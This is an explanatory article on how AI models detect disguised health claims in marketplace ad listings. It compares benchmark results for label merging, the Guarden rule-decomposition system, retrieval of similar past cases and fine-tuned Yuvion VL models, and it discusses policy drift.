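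Xu and colleagues conclude that ambiguous categories limit models more than long prompts do. This is plausible, but part of the improvement may come from the scoring. Suppose two old labels, "promises extra height" and "promises bone growth", are merged into one. If a model chose only the first label when the experts had chosen both, its answer would fail on full accuracy before the merger but pass afterward, even though the model understood the listing no better. This could help explain why GPT-4.1's gap between partial and full accuracy shrank from 21 points to 5. To separate the two effects, the researchers could convert the models' old answers to the merged labels and score them again.

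An operator has good reason to merge labels that lead to the same action. If staff would remove a listing for either kind of growth promise, asking a model to tell them apart only creates opportunities for error. The operator should keep labels separate when the law or the penalty differs.

The team also tested a longer version of the merged rules that included examples of permitted and forbidden content. The examples had little effect on the stronger models. GPT-4.1's partial accuracy on texts rose by half a point, while Qwen-Max's fell by almost two. MiniCPM, a small image model, lost seven points. Examples in a filter policy may still help human reviewers, but an operator should check whether they help the model it uses before paying to process them with every listing.

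### Why models miss disguised claims

A model can misread a picture, or read it correctly but not recognise which rule the picture breaks. Xu and colleagues found that image models often picked out the relevant words or objects but failed to connect them with a rule, particularly when the merchant had used a metaphor or a formatting trick.

With the tea listing, for example, a model might correctly identify that a woman nods off before finishing her cup, but treat this as a pleasant scene and never check it against the rule on health claims. In the study, harmless everyday words around a claim often caused this kind of error. Some weaker models also gave contradictory answers, labelling a listing as both compliant and in violation.

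Merchants sometimes disguise a claim by obscuring words in a picture, which causes models to misread or miss part of the text. Better text recognition would help with those listings, but it would not help models recognize euphemisms that are already legible.

### Splitting a rule into smaller questions

If models struggle to connect a picture with the right rule, one solution is to make the rule easier to apply. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, built a system called Guarden that does this for images. It works in three steps:

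1. Before any images arrive, a language model splits each rule into small statements joined by "and", "or" and "not".
2. For each image, other models find the objects, words and spatial relations that the statements mention.
3. The software marks each statement true or false, and ordinary code combines the answers into a verdict.

A simplified rule for the tea might be:

Forbidden = the product is a food AND (the text promises to treat a disease OR the picture does) AND NOT (an exemption applies)

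The researchers tested Guarden on images they judged against the CAP Code, the UK's rules for non-broadcast advertising. They compared it with several other methods, all using the same model, Google's Gemma 4. Their paper gives recall and F1 scores, which can be used to calculate approximate precision.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model the whole rule and the image | 57.5% | 57% | 57.1% |
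| ETA, which judges from descriptions of the image | 73.4% | 47% | 57.4% |
| CLUE, which turns the rule into a flat list of conditions | 55.3% | 37% | 44.2% |
| Guarden | 69.8% | 81% | 74.9% |

Guarden caught more violations than the whole-rule prompt and raised far fewer false alarms. CLUE also splits rules up but did worse than the whole-rule prompt, so the benefit of splitting seems to depend on preserving how the conditions relate to each other. In the tea rule, a flat list of conditions might not show that an exemption cancels the violation.

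ETA's results suggest that describing an image before judging it is not enough. ETA's recall was 16 points higher than the whole-rule prompt's, but its precision was about 10 points lower, and their F1 scores were nearly the same. This fits what Xu and colleagues found, since a better description doesn't indicate which rule applies.

Guarden works most naturally when each statement concerns something visible, such as a word or an object. Someone still has to decide whether "She nods off" promises to treat insomnia, but splitting the rule into statements lets staff see which one led to a wrong verdict and correct it.

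### Retrieving similar cases

Another approach is to show the model how experts judged similar listings. Xu and colleagues put 20% of their dataset into a library and used the other 80% as test questions. For each test listing, software compared the meaning of the texts or the appearance of the images to find the most similar items in the library, then added those items to the prompt.

The paper reports modest gains that varied a lot with how relevant the retrieved examples were. The examples helped most with ambiguous or metaphorical listings. The method would suit a marketplace that already has a large archive of decisions. If staff have ruled on a tea advertisement about nodding off, the model can use that decision when it reviews a similar one.

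Retrieval can also mislead, because the most similar-looking picture may show the same bottle with a different claim, and visual similarity is weak evidence of whether the claim is lawful. An operator could reduce this risk by retrieving two similar cases with opposite verdicts, although a small model may not be able to process the longer prompt.

### Training on disguised claims, and results from 2026

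In *Yuvion VL*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on EVADE-Bench's images. They also trained Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models on a large collection of safety data that included the benchmark's official training images, and called the result Yuvion VL. The scores below are full accuracy on separate test images, averaged over the one-category rules and both versions of the merged rules.

| Model | Full accuracy |
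|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion, with reasoning | 45.2% |
| Yuvion VL, 32 billion, with reasoning | 58.9% |

The general-purpose models had improved little. In the original EVADE results, the same average was 48.2% for GPT-4o and 45.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only two or three points below the newer models from the same companies. The comparison is rough because the original results cover all the images, while the newer ones cover only the test portion. AI companies have released stronger models since Qiu and colleagues published their results in June 2026, and those may do better.

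Xu and colleagues acknowledge that expert labels can be inconsistent in ambiguous cases, which may explain some of the slow progress. If two experts would label a picture differently, even an excellent model can't reliably predict which label is marked correct in the benchmark.

Training helped much more. The 32-billion-parameter model with reasoning gained almost 14 points, and the other three versions gained between 3 and 7. Some of the improvement may have come from the other safety data. The model may also have learned the annotators' habits in borderline cases. Learning those habits could be useful to a marketplace that wants decisions to match its own policy, but the model would also copy the staff's mistakes.

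Training may make a model worse at applying a policy that has changed. Qiu and colleagues tested whether models followed revised review standards for images with Chinese text. For the 32-billion-parameter model, training lowered the score from 58.6% to 48.3% without reasoning but raised it from 56.0% to 62.5% with reasoning. An operator that retrains a model to recognise disguised health claims should therefore also test it on rules that have just changed.

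Such changes are common in advertising review. *AdDriftBench*, by Song, Zeng and colleagues, describes two kinds of drift in short video advertisements: advertisers change their content to evade review, and platforms revise the guidelines that determine the correct labels. Review systems need new examples to catch new disguises, and their old examples can become wrong when a guideline changes. If a marketplace started to allow "calming" on herbal teas, staff would have to relabel every past listing rejected for that word before using it to train a model or adding it to a retrieval library.
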